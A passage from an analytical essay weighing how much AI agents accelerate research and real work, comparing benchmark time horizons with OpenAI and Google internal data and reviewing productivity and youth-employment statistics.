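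Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration will last. METR was free to share its main conclusions, which differed from what people who follow AI closely had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also concluded that Anthropic's models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

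News reports tended to omit that METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR measured output as benchmark scores, and it says the link between those scores and broader usefulness is uncertain. The assessment is good evidence that agents can help a company raise its scores faster, but a company could do that without narrowing the gap between scores and useful work.

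### How far benchmarks overstate what agents do at work

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, had already expressed doubts about recursive self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). In November he used the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task that agents can complete in real work. He compared horizons at 80% success, in four steps:

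1. Take a model's score on the ECI.
2. Convert the score into a time horizon, using the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons.
3. Use a company's data on the tasks its staff delegated to find the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time.
4. Divide the benchmark-based horizon by the one from inside the company.

For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he matched the models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The forecasts in *AI 2027* did worse, with ratios of 111 and 114.

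The twelve-minute figure is consistent with agents completing nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours, though it sounds implausibly short. METR's curve, drawn through OpenAI's October success rates of 46% and 35%, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The success rate at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents fail at a fair number of short tasks even though they complete a fair number of long ones.

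One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may not be the right measure, and his conversion from ECI scores to time horizons does appear to make the horizons much too long. In METR's tests in November, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, while Naam's converted figure is almost the same number of hours at 80% success. In METR's earlier results, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If the conversion exaggerates every model's horizon by that much, the ratio for OpenAI drops from 33 to between 6 and 8, and the ratio for Google from 41 to between 7 and 10.

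Comparing the 50% horizons avoids the conversion altogether.

| Comparison | Horizon from benchmarks | Horizon inside OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, best model in September, 80% success | 26.7 hours | About 12 minutes | 133 |
| Naam, matched models, 80% success | About 6.6 hours | About 12 minutes | 33 |
| METR's November tests, 50% success | Up to 27 hours | About 2.2 hours | 12 |

Even 12 is probably a little high, because METR tested the best public models in November, while OpenAI's staff were using whatever models they had in October.

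Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that data from those two companies make agents look worse than they are. Matching the models already addresses most of this objection, and is why the ratio falls from 133 to 33. Anthropic's staff might still get more out of a given model than OpenAI's do, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. But the horizons inside OpenAI and Google are so similar that poor use of agents at one company is unlikely to be the explanation.

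The remaining objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that is in another team's system, or to pursue an idea that could never work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would be about 33 minutes instead of 16.

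Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two, but probably not much more. If they made up over 20% of short tasks, agents could never reach 80% success on tasks of any length, and Naam's internal horizons would not exist.

The largest part of the difference may come from whose working time is counted. METR's hours are for someone new to a project, and the contractors in its repair experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task, and it isn't clear whether the estimates assume a newcomer or a researcher who knows the code. If they assume the researcher, a ratio of 12 is about what one would expect from METR's experiment, and both measurements could be right.

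This doesn't help employers much, since they mostly compare agents with their existing staff. For that comparison, a two-hour horizon at 50% success is more realistic than a 27-hour one. Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much work a company can delegate, although a ratio of around 10 is easier to defend than 33.

Naam also argues that horizons are growing much more slowly at work than on benchmarks. Whether the data support him depends on the success rate used. The same curve-fitting for March gives OpenAI a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but not dramatically so. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, which supports his claim.

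These 80% figures are shaky because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Impossible tasks would also hold back the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one, as would researchers giving harder problems to better agents. Still, if growth at 80% is this slow, agents are getting better at finishing difficult tasks occasionally but hardly any better at finishing easy ones reliably, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

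### Other companies, productivity and jobs

Hardly any other companies publish data this detailed. Evidence for the rest of the economy comes mainly from surveys and national statistics, and most of it covers all kinds of AI, not just agents.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) brings together several surveys of AI adoption. The share of people who say they use AI at work has generally risen, although some recent surveys show a fall. Adoption is already widespread among firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and is highest among American firms. The firms expect to use more AI over the next three years in every application except text generation.

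AI can be widely adopted and still have a very small effect. In a simple count of adopters, a firm where three people ask a chatbot to polish their emails counts the same as one where a hundred researchers run agents all day. The Federal Reserve economists found that most firms were closer to the first example.

The Stanford lab also tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of the seven is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment can't account for. It had not broken from recent levels.

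The lab, however, uses "transformation" to mean explosive growth, in which machines replace workers so well that adding more machines is enough to keep the economy growing. An AI that made every office in the country 5% more productive would be a great success but would fall far short of this.

The more positive indicators are also hard to attribute to agents. The lab counts the rise in capital's share of income as strong evidence, but that share has been rising for a long time. It counts computing equipment's share of all business equipment as mild evidence. That share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only recovered to its level in the early 2000s. It would also rise whenever companies built data centres, even if nobody got useful work out of them.

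A rough calculation shows why a real gain might not be visible yet. Suppose 5% of all working hours in a country go to tasks agents can take over, and agents halve the time people spend on them, saving 2.5% of all hours. If people use the saved time as productively as the rest of their working hours, output rises by about 2.6%. Spread over three years, this adds less than 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which can easily change by that much for unrelated reasons. If people spend half the saved time checking the agents' work, the gain is half as large and harder to see.

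Employment data are more detailed. The Stanford lab uses records from the payroll company ADP to track 25,000 American firms. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the lab could identify. Since then, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed.

The difference is much larger for workers aged 22 to 25.

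| Group | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, growth per year | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25, growth per year | −3.8% | 2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25, total by April 2026 | About −12% | About 7% |

Young people in software development and customer service lost many jobs. But young people held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely affects the total.

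Young people's employment tended to shrink, or grow less, in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to AI. It showed no clear connection with how often people use AI as a collaborator. This is what one would expect if AI were doing the work that companies used to give to beginners. If employers are getting the same work done with fewer people, productivity has risen, but people looking for a first job are worse off.

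Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. The Stanford lab cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline. Studies of total employment by the Budget Lab at Yale and others found no effect from AI.

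Agents in particular can't have caused most of the decline, because it began well before they could do much unattended. The Stanford sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years it covers, so it doesn't include the jobs and output of new companies, which some optimists expect to benefit most from agents.

A controlled trial could isolate the effect of agents, but METR's second trial had problems because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Comparing firms avoids that problem, but the firms that adopt agents first are probably already better managed or growing faster.

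### Why weak early effects fit both cases

Before a company benefits from agents, someone has to connect them to its systems, decide which tasks to delegate, rewrite procedures and train staff. None of this work produces anything that customers buy, so output per worker dips before it rises. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve.

Suppose two companies each have 100 employees and normally produce 100 units a year. In the first year, each assigns ten people to the changeover to agents, and the agents make the other 90 employees 5% more productive. At one company, the agents and the new procedures keep improving. Its productivity gain reaches 12% in the second year, when the changeover needs eight people, and 25% in the third, when it needs two. At the other company, the gain stays at 5%, and the changeover needs five people in the second year and none in the third.

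| Year | Output where agents pay off | Output where agents disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 103 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 122.5 | 105 |

After a year, nobody could tell the two companies apart by their output, and both would look worse off than if they had never bought an agent. Giving up on the agent then would be a mistake in one company but sensible in the other.

National figures take even longer to diverge because companies don't all adopt agents at once. With one company in ten adopting them each year, total output that starts at 100 is 102 in the third year if agents pay off everywhere and 99.9 if they disappoint everywhere. A difference of about 2 percent over three years is small enough to miss.

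Even companies that make agents take time to adopt them. For the first few months after OpenAI released Codex to the public, its own staff still used ChatGPT as their default AI tool for work, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). They had easy access, technical skill and good reason to be enthusiastic, so a hospital or an insurer would presumably take longer.

People on both sides can therefore use the lag to explain weak results, and someone who thinks agents are simply not very useful can cite the same figures.

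Computers raised a similar puzzle. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Computers show that a real gain can follow a long delay, but other technologies with weak early effects never mattered much.

The longer companies have had agents, the less well time lags explain a small rise in output. Agents that can often finish a day's work are less than a year old, so no company has yet had them for the three years in the example. A company that began reorganising around them in early 2026 would reach its third year in 2028. If its output is still only 5% higher by then, and the agents' scores have kept rising, adjustment will no longer be a good explanation.
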